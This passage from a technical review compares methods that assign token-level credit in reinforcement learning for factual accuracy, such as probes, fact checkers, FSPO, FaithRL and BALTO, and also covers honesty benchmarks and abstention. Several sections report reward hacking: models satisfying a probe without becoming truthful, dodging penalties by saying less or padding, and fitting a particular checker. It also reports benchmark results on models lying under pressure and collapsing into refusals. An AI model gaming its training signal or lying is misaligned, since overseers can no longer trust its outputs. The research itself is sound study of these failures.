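where $c$ sets the strength of the adjustment and $\epsilon_c$ limits it. In a failed response, the least consistent steps get the largest penalties. The true steps still get a penalty, but a smaller one.

In the earlier group of eight biographies, five give 1943 and three give 1947. If all responses count equally, a sentence with the false year, 1947, gets two votes for and five against, for a score of −3. A sentence with the true year scores +1. The method would put more of the blame on the sentence containing the error, but it could not separate "1947" from "Lyon" within that sentence.

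Self-consistency fails in other cases. If the model guesses a different year each time, every sentence with a year scores −7, including one that happens to be right. If all eight biographies give 1947, the false sentence scores +7 and gets less blame than anything that differs between the biographies. An invented prize that appears in only one biography scores 0, because the others neither support nor contradict it. Self-consistency therefore works best on occasional errors about things the model usually gets right, which are also the errors that exact values penalize most.

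The measured effect on hallucination was small. On the hallucination benchmark HaluEval, Qwen3-4B-Base scored 52.4%, compared with 51.1% after GRPO and 54.3% with another method that rewards factual accuracy at each step. The largest gain was in mathematics, where the score on AIME 2025 rose from 26.7% to 43.3% (8 to 13 of 30 problems).

### Probes as a source of reward

A model's activations may contain more information about its errors than its probabilities do. To extract it, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that reads activations and predicts a property of the text, such as whether a claim is false. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, built a training method around such probes, called reinforcement learning from feature rewards, or RLFR. They applied it to Gemma-3-12B-IT as follows:

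1. **Label claims.** The model answers questions that call for long, factual responses. A larger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, picks out the claims that one could check and uses web search to label each as supported or not.
2. **Train two probes to find errors.** One marks the tokens that make up a claim. The other reads the activations across that claim and estimates the probability that it is a hallucination.
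3. **Ask for a correction.** When the second probe raises an alarm, the model sees the claim again in a separate context. It chooses to keep, retract or correct the claim and writes a response to match.
4. **Score the correction.** Two further probes, one for retractions and one for corrections, estimate whether the response has dealt with the error. The original model also judges whether it is readable and on topic, and the reward is the product of these scores.
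5. **Train the model.** Reinforcement learning makes successful retractions and corrections more likely over 360 steps.

The questions came from LongFact++, a dataset by Obeso and colleagues (2025). Prasad and colleagues cite them for earlier work on using activations to monitor models, and RLFR uses that kind of monitoring as a reward.

The complete system reduced hallucinations by 58%. This is the figure when the model writes 32 possible corrections for each flagged claim, the probes help select the best, and the system inserts it into the text before the model continues. The reduction has three parts:

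| Source of the reduction | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| The trained model makes fewer false claims on its own | 10 |
| Corrections placed in the text make the rest of the response more accurate | 35 |
| The corrections resolve the errors they address | 13 |

Only the first part is a change in how the model writes without help. When the system did not insert corrections into the text, the total reduction was 31%. The untrained model achieved a similar reduction when the system monitored it and inserted corrections, so the probes and corrections were useful without reinforcement learning.

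The model made an average of 63.4 checkable claims per response after training, compared with 63.6 before, so the 10-point reduction did not come from saying less. Gemini preferred the trained model's responses to the original model's about half the time. Gemini supplied the training labels and the final measurements, so any consistent mistakes it made would affect both.

In RLFR, probes locate the false claim, but the reward goes to the tokens of the correction, and nothing directly penalizes the tokens that made the claim false. RLFR therefore does not test whether probes can assign token credit. Training still changed the model's probabilities 10% to 20% more on unsupported claims than on supported ones, though this varied considerably between runs.

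A developer could use the error-finding probe more directly, by penalizing the claims it flags. On labelled claims, it ranked a hallucination above a supported claim 94% of the time. In actual use, it relied on the other probe to find the claims, and 85% of its flags were correct, so about one in seven penalties would fall on a true claim. It also caught only 56% of the hallucinations. The missed errors could be a bigger problem, because they probably include many false claims that the model is confident about, and training would not correct those.

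A probe used as a reward can also lose accuracy during training, because the model may learn to satisfy the probe without becoming more truthful. Prasad and colleagues tried to limit this by computing rewards from a frozen copy of the original model. They found no loss of accuracy in their run, where the probes selected corrections as well from the trained model's activations as from the original's.

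### A separate detector for false tokens

*Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2026) trains a separate model, TokenHD, to score each token of a finished response. TokenHD does not use the activations of the model that wrote the response. Four other language models mark the false passages in mathematics solutions, and TokenHD learns from a weighted average of their marks. False tokens are rare, so training gives them extra weight.

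The first column of results below shows the F1 score of each model's marks against the reference labels in flawed solutions from MATH-500. The second shows how much of each correct solution the model left unmarked.

| Detector | Flawed solutions (F1) | Correct solutions left unmarked |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B before training | 9.9 | 98.9% |
| TokenHD, 0.6 billion parameters | 63.6 | 94.8% |
| TokenHD, 8 billion parameters | 64.6 | 98.7% |
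| QwQ-32B, a reasoning model | 55.1 | 99.8% |
| o4-mini | 71.4 | 99.9% |

A very small model trained on token labels thus marked errors better than a reasoning model more than 50 times its size. But GPT-5 and o3 produced the reference labels, so the scores measure agreement with those models. A larger detector was barely better at finding errors but raised fewer false alarms. In a correct 500-token solution, the smallest detector would wrongly mark about 26 tokens and the largest about 6. Even 6 would be a lot in factual writing, since a *BALTO* answer of that length has roughly 14 unsupported tokens.

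TokenHD and the RLFR probes learned from labels that mark where the errors are, whereas a critic learns from one score per response. A critic that starts from the policy's network has access to much the same activations as a probe. The probes' success on factual claims therefore suggests that the network contains some information about which claims are false, and that critics often miss errors because a single score provides too little information about where the errors are.

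## Credit from a fact checker

A fact checker can locate an error, so training does not have to infer its location from a fall in value. Typically, a language model splits the response into claims and checks each one against supplied documents or search results. The training code then matches each verdict to the tokens that contain the claim and converts it into a number for those tokens. The number can be a reward or an advantage, and this choice determines which tokens are penalized for an error.

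Suppose the checker finds that "Ada Moreau was born in Lyon in 1947" is false, and PPO receives a reward of −1 at "1947". Generalized advantage estimation spreads that penalty over the tokens before it. If the critic predicts 0 everywhere and $\lambda=0.95$, the year gets −1 and "Lyon" gets −0.90. Correct words just before the error are therefore penalized almost as much as the error itself, while distant sentences receive little of the penalty.

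An exact critic with $\lambda=0$ would divide the penalty as it did with a single score, so for the model that guesses the year, most of the blame would still fall on "in". A reward at the end of the claim therefore doesn't ensure that the false word gets the blame. To ensure that, developers have to bypass the critic and use the checker's labels directly as advantages.

### Errors marked by people

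Early work assigned credit through rewards. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) asked annotators to mark errors in answers that a small model, T5-large, had written from supplied passages. Annotators seldom agreed on exactly where an error began and ended, but they agreed reasonably well on whether a sentence contained a factual error, so the researchers trained a reward model to judge whole sentences. It gave +1 or −1 at the last token of each sentence. The researchers then used PPO to train the language model on this reward and others for relevance and completeness.

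The reward model found no factual error in 81.6% of the resulting sentences, compared with 78.1% after training on preferences between whole answers and 74.9% before either kind of training. Human evaluators ranked the three models in the same order. This is only weak evidence that locating errors helps, because marked errors and preferences also differ in content. The preference model picked the better answer only 57.2% of the time, so its scores were a poor training signal at any level of detail.

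The same paper has a cleaner comparison, though it concerns toxic language. An automatic scorer rated either the complete text or the change in toxicity after each sentence. The sentence rewards add up to the same total, apart from a constant, so only their placement differs. Average worst-case toxicity fell from 0.192 to 0.130 with one score and to 0.081 with sentence scores, which also reduced it faster. Placing rewards where they are earned can evidently speed up learning a good deal, as expected if doing so removes noise.

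### Errors planted at a known point

*KCTS* avoids the expense of annotators by generating its own errors. It cuts a true response at a random token, replaces the source with unrelated text, and has a language model finish the response with high randomness. The original tokens are labelled 1 and the new ones 0. In other examples, it pairs an unchanged response with an unrelated source and labels every token 0.

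A scorer trained on these labels then steered a frozen model, Flan-T5-XL, as it wrote replies based on a supplied text. This tests whether labels that locate the error make a better scorer, but it isn't reinforcement learning, because steering changes how the model picks tokens without updating its parameters. Replies steered by the scorer trained on planted errors had a groundedness score of 87.9. The same steering procedure gave 83.5 with a scorer trained on randomly shortened responses, each labelled with the verdict on the full response. The unsteered model scored 75.7.

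Another baseline gave every token the label of its whole response, as a critic's training target does at $\lambda=1$, and scored 81.1. That scorer used a somewhat different steering method, so the comparison is less exact. The planted labels are also imperfect, because the first few words of a continuation may still be true.

### A reward for each statement

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *On-Policy Self-Alignment with Fine-grained Knowledge Feedback for Hallucination Mitigation*, moved from sentences to single statements. In their method, RLFH, the policy checks its own responses. It extracts the statements from a response, compares each one with retrieved Wikipedia text, and assigns it to one of five categories from correct to wrong. It also rates how informative each statement is. The truthfulness reward goes to each statement's last token, and PPO trains the model on the resulting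 rewards.

They compared three ways of delivering this feedback. The scores below are the average share of correct statements in a response, over two question-answering datasets and a set of biographies. A larger model, Qwen2.5-72B, did the final checking.

| Reward | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 63.9% | 63.8% |
| One per response | 64.7% | 65.1% |
| One per sentence | 66.9% | 65.5% |
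| One per statement | 68.6% | 66.8% |

Finer rewards did better for both models, which is direct evidence that placing rewards more precisely helps on factual text. The results on biographies were mixed. With a reward for each statement, Qwen answered only 59.3% of the biography prompts, down from 73.1% before training and 65.4% with one reward per response. Llama's average score on biographies was higher with statement rewards (55.8% against 51.6%), but the counts of correct and incorrect statements imply that 61% of all its statements were correct, compared with 63% for the single reward. The average weights every biography equally, while the percentage of all statements gives longer biographies more weight.

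### Flipping the sign

In 2025, researchers began to apply a fact checker's verdicts to the advantages of GRPO, which has no critic to redistribute them. *The Hallucination Dilemma* (Li and Ng, 2025) addresses reasoning models that reach an answer through false intermediate statements. Its method, FSPO, uses a small checking model to compare each sentence of the reasoning with evidence. A sentence scores +1 if the evidence supports it, −1 if the evidence contradicts it and 0 otherwise. The response's reward is the average of its sentence scores, plus 1 if the final answer is right.

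GRPO turns these rewards into an advantage $A_i$ for each response. FSPO then flips the sign for any sentence whose verdict disagrees with it, so a supported sentence in a bad response earns praise and a contradicted sentence in a good response earns blame. One can write the rule more simply:

$$\hat A_{i,t}=\begin{cases}+|A_i| & \text{if the sentence is supported}\\-|A_i| & \text{if the sentence is contradicted}\\A_i & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

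If a biography of Moreau has an advantage of −0.58, every token of the sentence with the wrong year gets −0.58, and every token of a supported sentence gets +0.58. The same two sentences would get the same weights in a biography with an advantage of +0.58. For any sentence with a clear verdict, the verdict now determines the direction of the update, and the response's advantage affects only its size.

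Li and Ng trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 questions that require combining facts and 8,000 mathematics problems. Its share of truthful answers on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, rose from 38.2% to 58.4%. On HaluEval, where the model picks the correct answer from two, accuracy rose from 48.0% to 83.0%. FSPO also scored higher than GRPO on HaluEval throughout training, even when GRPO's reward included the same sentence scores, so the flipping seems to have helped. However, choosing between two answers is a different skill from writing without errors, and later tests of written answers were less favourable.

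The rule can give a positive total weight to a response that scored below its group's average. Suppose a response with an advantage of −1 has 40 tokens in supported sentences and 4 in contradicted ones. Its token weights add up to +36. The rule always reinforces supported text, regardless of what else the model might have written there, so it loses the comparison with alternatives that makes an advantage informative. Flipping the sign also has no effect when every response in a group has the same score, because the advantages are all zero.

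### Starting again from the last faithful sentence

In *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*, Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026) studied small reasoning models that answer questions from a supplied passage. On one set of questions, 67.4% of the answers from a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 were faithful to the passage, but only 6% of its chains of reasoning were free of unfaithful sentences. Training with ordinary GRPO, which rewarded the final answer, made the answers more faithful but the reasoning less faithful.

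When the final answer is right, the FaithRL method uses the checker to score each sentence of the reasoning, giving +1 if it is faithful and −1 if it is not. When the answer is wrong, every token gets −1. The algorithm then subtracts the average reward per token across the group.

FaithRL also cuts the reasoning just before the first unfaithful sentence and has the model write a new continuation from there. Let $R$ be the reward of the original response and $R'$ that of the new one. The shared beginning appears in both, so its average reward is $(R+R')/2$. Relative to that average, the original ending gets $-(R'-R)/2$ and the new ending gets $+(R'-R)/2$. This resembles the sampled values in VinePPO, with one original and one new continuation and the branch point set by a checker. It compares two continuations of the same prefix, which the sentence labels alone do not do.

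The table gives averages over five datasets. Accuracy here measures word overlap with the reference answer.

| Method | 1.5B: faithful | 1.5B: accuracy | Qwen3-1.7B: faithful | Qwen3-1.7B: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 66.2% | 44.9% | 90.1% | 69.3% |
| GRPO | 77.3% | 38.7% | 81.8% | 69.9% |
| FSPO | 69.5% | 54.2% | 90.2% | 69.5% |
| FaithRL | 79.8% | 62.3% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
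| FaithRL without resampling | 67.2% | 54.3% | – | – |

FaithRL did best on both models. Without resampling, however, its sentence rewards left the smaller model's answers barely more faithful than before training and much less faithful than GRPO's. Most of the gain in faithfulness therefore depended on comparing continuations. 83% of the new continuations earned a higher reward, although 61% still contained a hallucination, compared with 88% of the originals.

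### Balanced labels

*BALTO* locates the words that make a claim false. Li and colleagues give the checker, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, the question, the documents and the response. In one pass, it extracts the claims, checks each against the documents and copies out the shortest span responsible for each error. If the figure in "total revenue declined by 11.4% in 2024" is wrong, the checker copies out only "11.4%". A matching procedure then finds the tokens that contain this text. If the checker can't isolate the error, the whole claim counts as false.

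Let $N^-$ be the number of tokens in error spans and $N^+$ the number in supported claims. When both are above zero, the advantages are

$$A_t=\begin{cases}-1 & \text{in an error span}\\[2pt] N^-/N^+ & \text{in a supported claim}\\[2pt] 0 & \text{elsewhere}\end{cases}$$

True words inside a false claim, such as "revenue" in the example, count as "elsewhere". The weights of any such response add up to zero:

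$$N^-\times(-1)+N^+\times\frac{N^-}{N^+}=-N^-+N^-=0$$

For example, take a response with 4 false tokens and 40 true ones:

| Tokens | Number | Weight of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In error spans | 4 | −1 | −4 |
| In supported claims | 40 | +0.1 | +4 |
| All others | any | 0 | 0 |

If the model adds another 40 true tokens, the weight of each true token falls to +0.05, so padding the response leaves their total at +4. A response without errors gets no weights, and one with errors but no supported claims gets only the penalties. The rest of the algorithm is GRPO's clipped objective, divided by the number of tokens in error spans and supported claims (44 before the padding).

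This is a different kind of balance from the one that defines an advantage. A true advantage averages zero over the tokens the model might have chosen at one prefix, whereas BALTO's weights add up to zero over the tokens of one response. They also ignore how likely the model was to get the year right:

| Source of the weight | Guesses: "in" | Guesses: "1947" | Knows: "in" | Knows: "1947" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
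| Exact values, single score | −0.57 | −0.05 | −0.06 | −0.90 |
| BALTO's labels | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 |

The labels mark where the error begins for both models and never penalize the decision to give a year. When the checker is right, they locate the false token better than exact values do.

Labels also help with confident errors, though by less than the difference in penalties would imply. Suppose the model writes 1947 with a probability of 98% and the true year otherwise, and the rest of the biography is correct. The false year gets an advantage of −0.02 from exact values and −1 from BALTO, but averaged over many samples, both lower the logit of "1947" by about 0.02. With exact values, nearly all of that decrease comes from the rare samples with the true year, which have an advantage of +0.98, whereas with labels it comes from the false samples. A group of eight samples will contain no true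 year 85% of the time, and the model can still learn something from those groups if it has labels.

Li and colleagues make a similar argument in general terms. As the chance of an error-free response approaches zero, the average update from GRPO with a pass-or-fail reward shrinks to nothing, while BALTO's does not. They also prove that BALTO's updates are less noisy than GRPO's if

$$4\,\mathbb{E}[(N^-)^2]<T$$

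where $T$ is the length of the response. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, and it is quite strict. Four false tokens satisfy it in any response longer than 64 tokens. But a 500-token response with the average share of errors from their own pilot study has about 14, and $4\times14^2$ is 784. The proof also leaves out clipping and division by length. In training, BALTO's gradients were 7 to 11 times smaller than those of the response-level methods. Most of its weights are zero or close to it, so small gradients are to be expected and do not show that the updates were less noisy for their size.

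### What the extra precision bought

Li and colleagues compared BALTO with FSPO and two versions of GRPO. One version of GRPO used a reward of 1 for a response without errors and 0 otherwise, and the other used the share of claims that the documents supported. Because all four methods used the same checker, this comparison is the most direct test of whether the location of credit matters for factual text.

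Each cell below gives the reported faithfulness, informativeness and Q-Score, in that order. Faithfulness is the percentage of responses with no unsupported claim. Informativeness is the percentage of responses with at least as many claims as the untrained model's response to the same question. The Q-Score is the product of the two.

| Method | Qwen3-8B, RAGTruth | Qwen3-8B, FinLLM-Eval | Qwen3-4B, RAGTruth | Qwen3-4B, FinLLM-Eval |
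|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40.4 / – / 40.4 | 34.6 / – / 34.6 | 62.2 / – / 62.2 | 57.1 / – / 57.1 |
| GRPO, pass or fail | 89.8 / 55.6 / 49.9 | 90.2 / 39.1 / 35.3 | 89.8 / 21.3 / 19.1 | 82.0 / 23.3 / 19.1 |
| GRPO, share of true claims | 92.0 / 73.8 / 67.9 | 91.7 / 51.1 / 46.9 | 93.1 / 50.9 / 47.4 | 78.2 / 43.6 / 34.1 |
| FSPO | 73.1 / 84.9 / 62.1 | 59.4 / 82.0 / 48.7 | 87.3 / 57.3 / 50.0 | 77.4 / 42.9 / 33.2 |
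| BALTO | 98.4 / 71.1 / 70.0 | 92.5 / 57.9 / 53.6 | 94.0 / 56.7 / 53.3 | 88.7 / 42.1 / 37.3 |

BALTO was the most faithful method in every column and had the highest combined score of the trained models. Its lead over GRPO with the graded reward was modest. For Qwen3-8B on the financial questions of FinLLM-Eval, the two were almost equally faithful (92.5% and 91.7%), and BALTO's advantage was keeping more claims. On RAGTruth, BALTO was more faithful but kept slightly fewer claims. One reward per response therefore provides much of the benefit of training with a fact checker, as long as that reward reflects how many claims are true.

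Finer credit can also do worse than a single score. With Qwen3-8B, FSPO was less faithful than both versions of GRPO, by 17 to 19 percentage points on RAGTruth and by more than 30 on FinLLM-Eval. It kept more claims than any other trained model, and many of them were false.

The untrained Qwen3-4B has a higher combined score than BALTO on both datasets, 62.2 against 53.3 and 57.1 against 37.3. This is partly because informativeness is measured against the untrained model's own responses, so that model automatically scores 100% and its combined score equals its faithfulness. A trained response with 19 claims counts as uninformative if the original had 20, even if the missing claim was false. Still, fewer than half of BALTO's responses to the financial questions had as many claims as the untrained model's, so the smaller model clearly became briefer.

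The checker that trained the models also scored them, so other measures provide a partial check. ConFiQA uses documents that deliberately contradict well-known facts, and its answers were scored by a rule-based comparison with reference answers. On this test, Qwen3-8B scored 80.2% with BALTO and 74.4% with the better version of GRPO. A separate judge, DeepSeek-V3.2, usually chose BALTO's responses over those from other methods. The exception was Qwen3-4B on FinLLM-Eval, where GRPO with the graded reward won 57.7% of the comparisons.

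### Short answers and padding

A penalty for false claims is easy to avoid by making fewer claims. In the table, the pass-or-fail reward left Qwen3-4B with only about a fifth of its responses as full as before. Token labels do not remove the problem by themselves, as BALTO's own variants show. These results are for Qwen3-8B on FinLLM-Eval:

| Variant | Faithfulness | Informativeness | Combined score |
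|---|---|---|---|
| BALTO | 92.5 | 57.9 | 53.6 |
| No positive weights | 78.2 | 36.1 | 28.2 |
| Positive weights halved | 87.5 | 43.4 | 38.0 |
| Positive weights doubled | 90.2 | 54.1 | 48.8 |
| Fixed weight of +0.3 for true tokens | 40.6 | 62.4 | 25.3 |
| Fixed weight of +1 for true tokens | 49.6 | 77.4 | 38.4 |
| Penalty on the whole false claim | 82.4 | 46.8 | 38.6 |

Without positive weights, the model made fewer claims and more of its responses contained errors. Precisely targeted penalties alone therefore performed worse than GRPO with its single graded score, which reached 46.9.

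The fixed weights caused the opposite failure. With +1 for every true token, the example response gets +40 for its true text and −4 for its errors, and adding safe facts always raises its total. The model wrote more, but only about half of its responses were free of errors. Its results resemble FSPO's, including on RAGTruth (72.2% faithful with the fixed weight and 73.1% with FSPO), which makes sense because FSPO also rewards supported text regardless of the alternatives. BALTO's positive weights avoid this by shrinking as the errors become rarer.

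A fixed weight of +0.3 was worse than +1 on all three measures, so the results do not follow a smooth pattern. The balance therefore seems to matter a good deal, but the exact figures may be partly due to chance.

Penalizing the whole claim lowered the combined score from 53.6 to 38.6, again below the graded version of GRPO. The model often needs the true words in a false claim, such as the company's name or the year. In RLFH, by contrast, coarse sentence rewards beat a single score. One plausible reason is that PPO compares those rewards with a critic's prediction, while BALTO applies its labels to the tokens without such a baseline. Li and colleagues suggest using BALTO's labels as rewards in PPO, but have not tried it.

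Other methods try to prevent the same two failures with extra rewards. RLFH's reward for informativeness grows with the logarithm of what a sentence contributes, so it heavily penalizes empty sentences but gives little extra reward for overfilling one. This was not always enough. When Wen and colleagues replaced Llama's own judgments with those of DeepSeek-V2-Lite, training reduced the number of correct statements per biography from 17.6 to 5.7. When Llama judged itself, the number after training was 17.3.

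Nie and colleagues found that rewarding faithful steps led models to write steps that were true but added nothing. FaithRL therefore reduces the reward for a sentence that closely resembles an earlier one, and reduces it further each time the model repeats the point. Removing this deduction lowered faithfulness by about two percentage points. The deduction penalizes repetition but would not penalize an irrelevant fact that is new.

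Wu and colleagues had already shown in 2023 that such rewards conflict strongly. When they removed the reward for relevance, average response length rose from 102 to 179 and the model copied large parts of the source passages. Removing the reward for factual accuracy instead reduced the length to 78, and the model answered directly, often with invented details.

### When the checker is wrong

Token labels are only as good as the checker, and each step of the process can fail. Li and colleagues had people review its work on 90 responses:

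| Step | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the claims | 98.4% | 88.8% |
| Judging a claim unsupported | 81.3% | 92.4% |
| Finding the false tokens in a correctly flagged claim | 94.6% | 89.8% |

Nearly one in five claims the checker flagged was actually supported. If the steps fail independently, training penalizes about three-quarters of the tokens it should (0.888 × 0.924 × 0.898 ≈ 0.74).

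To see how much such mistakes matter, they corrupted the labels further. Dropping 20% of the false tokens lowered the combined score on FinLLM-Eval from 53.6 to 48.7. Labelling 20% of the true tokens as false lowered it to 33.2. The second test corrupts many more labels because true tokens are much more common. In the example response, it would add 8 true tokens to the 4 false ones, so two-thirds of the penalty would fall on true text. The real checker wrongly flags a much smaller share of true tokens. Still, the result shows why a detector for this purpose needs very few false alarms, even if that means missing some errors.

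The choice of checker can determine whether training helps. FaithRL normally uses HHEM-2.1, a small model built to detect unsupported text, which had a precision of 86% and a recall of 83% against human labels. When Nie and colleagues replaced it with Qwen3-8B, the average faithfulness of Qwen3-1.7B fell from 90.1% before training to 83.4% after.

The mistakes in these tests are at least partly random, but a checker can also be consistently wrong. When scored by the checker used to train it, the BALTO version of Qwen3-8B was more faithful on RAGTruth (98.4%) than Claude Opus 4.8 (96.3%), which had not trained against that checker. Some of that lead could come from learning what this checker accepts.

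Once a checker is in place, locating the errors takes little extra time. Asking for the exact false text as well as the verdict lengthened BALTO's checking time by 3%, and Li and colleagues estimate that it adds about 1% to each training step. Most of the time goes to verifying the claims, which a single factuality score for the whole response also requires. However, BALTO's checker was given the relevant documents. To check a biography of Ada Moreau written from memory, it would first have to find reliable evidence about her. Li and colleagues have proposed a version that does this but have not tested it.

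## What finer credit would do for honesty

Even if training puts all the blame on "1947", the argument for using value estimates to find errors also requires that making this token less likely makes the model more honest. Whether it does depends on what the model writes instead and what honesty means.

### Accuracy, honesty and calibration

A claim is accurate if it is true, and honest if it matches what the model believes. A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that 80% of the claims it makes with 80% confidence are true.

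To test honesty, researchers need a working definition of belief. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) define a model's belief as the answer it gives when nobody is pressing it to say something else, provided its answers to related questions agree. They define lying as making a statement that differs from this belief, intending someone to accept it as true.

Ada Moreau's birth year, 1943, shows how each property can occur without the other two:

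| Property | Year given to a neutral question | Year in the biography | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy alone | 1947 | 1943, because a user insists on it | Certain, though the model is often wrong when it gives in to users |
| Honesty alone | 1947 | 1947 | Certain, though the model is often wrong about obscure people |
| Calibration alone | 1943 | 1947, copied from a user's draft | 20%, and such drafts are right 20% of the time |

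A model that guesses fits none of these cases. If it gives a different year each time someone asks, the benchmark records it as having no belief about the year, so nothing it writes about the year can count as a lie. It is instead poorly calibrated, because it presents a guess as a fact.

The benchmark has 1,500 examples, each combining neutral questions about a fact with a prompt that pressures the model to misstate it. The six kinds of pressure include requests to invent statistics and to continue a draft that contains falsehoods (*Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models*, 2025). A language model extracts the claim from each response, and a program compares the claims. The results matched human labels in 86.4% of 150 checked examples.

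Ren and colleagues tested 30 models, none of which was plainly honest in more than 46% of cases. Among the ten models whose rates they list, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied least often (26.6%) and Grok 2 most often (63.0%). Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power had more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but tended to be less honest (−0.60), so greater accuracy does not guarantee greater honesty. The models date from early 2025 or before, so the rates are weak evidence about current systems.

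The rewards discussed so far compare claims with the world or with a document, not with the model's beliefs. Finer credit from these rewards would therefore mainly help a model learn to be accurate.

### What replaces a penalized year

Suppose the model has written "Ada Moreau was born in Lyon in" and gives 1947 a probability of 0.30, the true year 0.05, and other wrong years 0.65 between them. Training cuts 1947 to 0.10. If the other years share the freed probability in proportion to what they already had, each is multiplied by 0.90/0.70:

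| Year | Before | 1947 cut to 0.10 | 1947 removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1947 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 1943 (true) | 0.05 | 0.064 | 0.071 |
| Other wrong years | 0.65 | 0.836 | 0.929 |
| **Error rate** | **95%** | **93.6%** | **92.9%** |

Training has found the false token and made it much less likely, yet the model is wrong almost as often as before.

Real updates may help even less, because they favour the likeliest alternatives. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025) derives how a penalty on a sampled token $y$ changes the logits:

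$$\Delta z_y\propto-\pi_y(1-\pi_y),\qquad \Delta z_v\propto\pi_v\,\pi_y\quad\text{for every other token }v$$

Here $\pi_v$ is the probability of token $v$. Among the tokens that aren't penalized, this update raises the logits of the likelier ones more, which increases their probabilities relative to the rest. Equal increases would keep the probabilities in proportion. Peng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Sampled Token*, call this the squeeze effect. They show that when the penalized token is not the most likely one, the most likely token gains the most probability. *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (2026) proves a similar result for cases where a few options have nearly all the probability.

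In the example, suppose 1946 has a probability of 0.25 and forty other wrong years have 0.01 each. A single step large enough to cut 1947 to 0.10 would raise 1946 to about 0.41 and the true year only to 0.058. The error rate would be 94.2%, and the model would give 1946 a higher probability than it had given 1947.

Penalties work much better when the model already gives the right answer a good chance. If 1943 starts at 0.60, 1947 at 0.30 and the other years at 0.10 combined, the same cut lowers the error rate from 40% to 22.9%. In mathematics, the negative reinforcement study trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B only by penalizing wrong responses, and its accuracy on MATH rose from 63.2% to 75.7%. Before training, the model could already solve 96.9% of the problems at least once in 256 attempts.

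Some factual errors are also of this kind. In the Saint Basil's Cathedral example from Yeom and colleagues, cutting the probability of the wrong first token, "Mos", from 0.31 to 0.10 would raise that of "Saint" from 0.24 to about 0.32 and make it the most likely token.

With enough samples, training would penalize the other wrong years too and eventually leave only 1943. But that would teach the model one birth year, and training would have to repeat the process for the next obscure person. A more general lesson is not to give an exact year for someone the model knows little about. The model chooses whether to give one at "in", and exact values put most of the blame there when it is guessing.

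### Learning to leave the year out

A penalty on "1947" can shift probability to an admission of ignorance such as "an unknown year", but only in proportion to the small probability the admission already has. If that probability is 1%, the cut in the example raises it to 1.3%. Training can reinforce the admission directly only if it samples it, and at 1%, about 92% of groups of eight responses would not include it.

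*Mem-π* (2026) shows how much the starting probability can matter. It trains a model to decide whether to produce a memory for a task or abstain. When abstention started at about 50%, its rate settled within about 100 training steps. When it started near zero, the rate rose slowly to only about 21% and never caught up. This decision concerns memories rather than facts, but the exploration problem is the same. *Abstain-R1* (2026) avoids it by using written examples to teach the model to abstain before reinforcement learning begins.

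The reward also has to make abstaining worthwhile. Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong one costs $\lambda$ and an abstention earns 0. (This $\lambda$ is unrelated to the one in generalized advantage estimation.) If the answer has a chance $q$ of being right, the expected reward for answering is

$$m=q-\lambda(1-q)$$

which is positive only if $q>\lambda/(1+\lambda)$. A model with a 5% chance of guessing the year should abstain if $\lambda$ is above about 0.053. With no penalty, it should always guess. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) argues that rewards for correct outcomes alone therefore train models not to abstain. It cites results from a benchmark of 20 datasets, where training for reasoning made abstention 24% worse on average, though that average covers only two pairs of models.

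Paying for abstention can have the opposite effect. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, explain how a model can learn to refuse even questions it can answer. Let $v$ be the logit of answering instead of abstaining, $v_0$ its value before training, and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty for drifting from the original model. The gradient for one question is

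$$\sigma'(v)\left[m-\beta(v-v_0)\right],\qquad \sigma'(v)=\sigma(v)(1-\sigma(v))$$

If most training questions are too hard, $m$ is negative on average. Because all questions share the model's parameters, this also pushes the model towards abstaining on easy ones. As the probability of answering approaches zero, so does $\sigma'(v)$. Since $\sigma'(v)$ multiplies both the reward and the drift penalty, the pull back towards the original model fades along with the incentive to answer.

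They tested this on Qwen2.5-1.5B with short factual questions, using a training mixture in which answering every question would lose points. On 500 held-out questions that the model could usually answer, its median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten training steps in all three runs. When forced to answer, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time. When they removed the reward signal from the hard questions, the median stayed at 1.000. In a single run with a 7-billion-parameter model, the probability of answering also collapsed, and it began to recover only after about 6,000 steps.

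The model always chose between answering and abstaining at the first token, so imprecise credit is unlikely to explain the collapse. The model had failed to learn which questions it could answer. Che and colleagues restricted the first token to two fixed options and have not tested refusals in free text.

GRPO can also change the intended penalty. When at most one response in a group attempts an answer, dividing by the standard deviation gives a wrong answer the same weight as a right one, regardless of $\lambda$. The model then learns to answer when its chance of being right is above 50%, even though the intended threshold with $\lambda=4.5$ was 82%.

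Other researchers try to prevent excessive refusal by changing the reward or the data. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) adjusts the reward for abstaining according to the model's estimated chance of answering each question, and lowers it when a batch contains too many refusals. *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026) adds irrelevant text to documents that contain the answer, so that the model learns to answer from imperfect evidence. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards for abstaining can reduce wrong answers without much loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

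A model can give fewer false answers without having learned when to abstain. If it withholds half its answers at random, it will give half as many false ones, but the rest will be no more reliable. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares methods that answer the same share of questions, across three models and three sets of factual questions.

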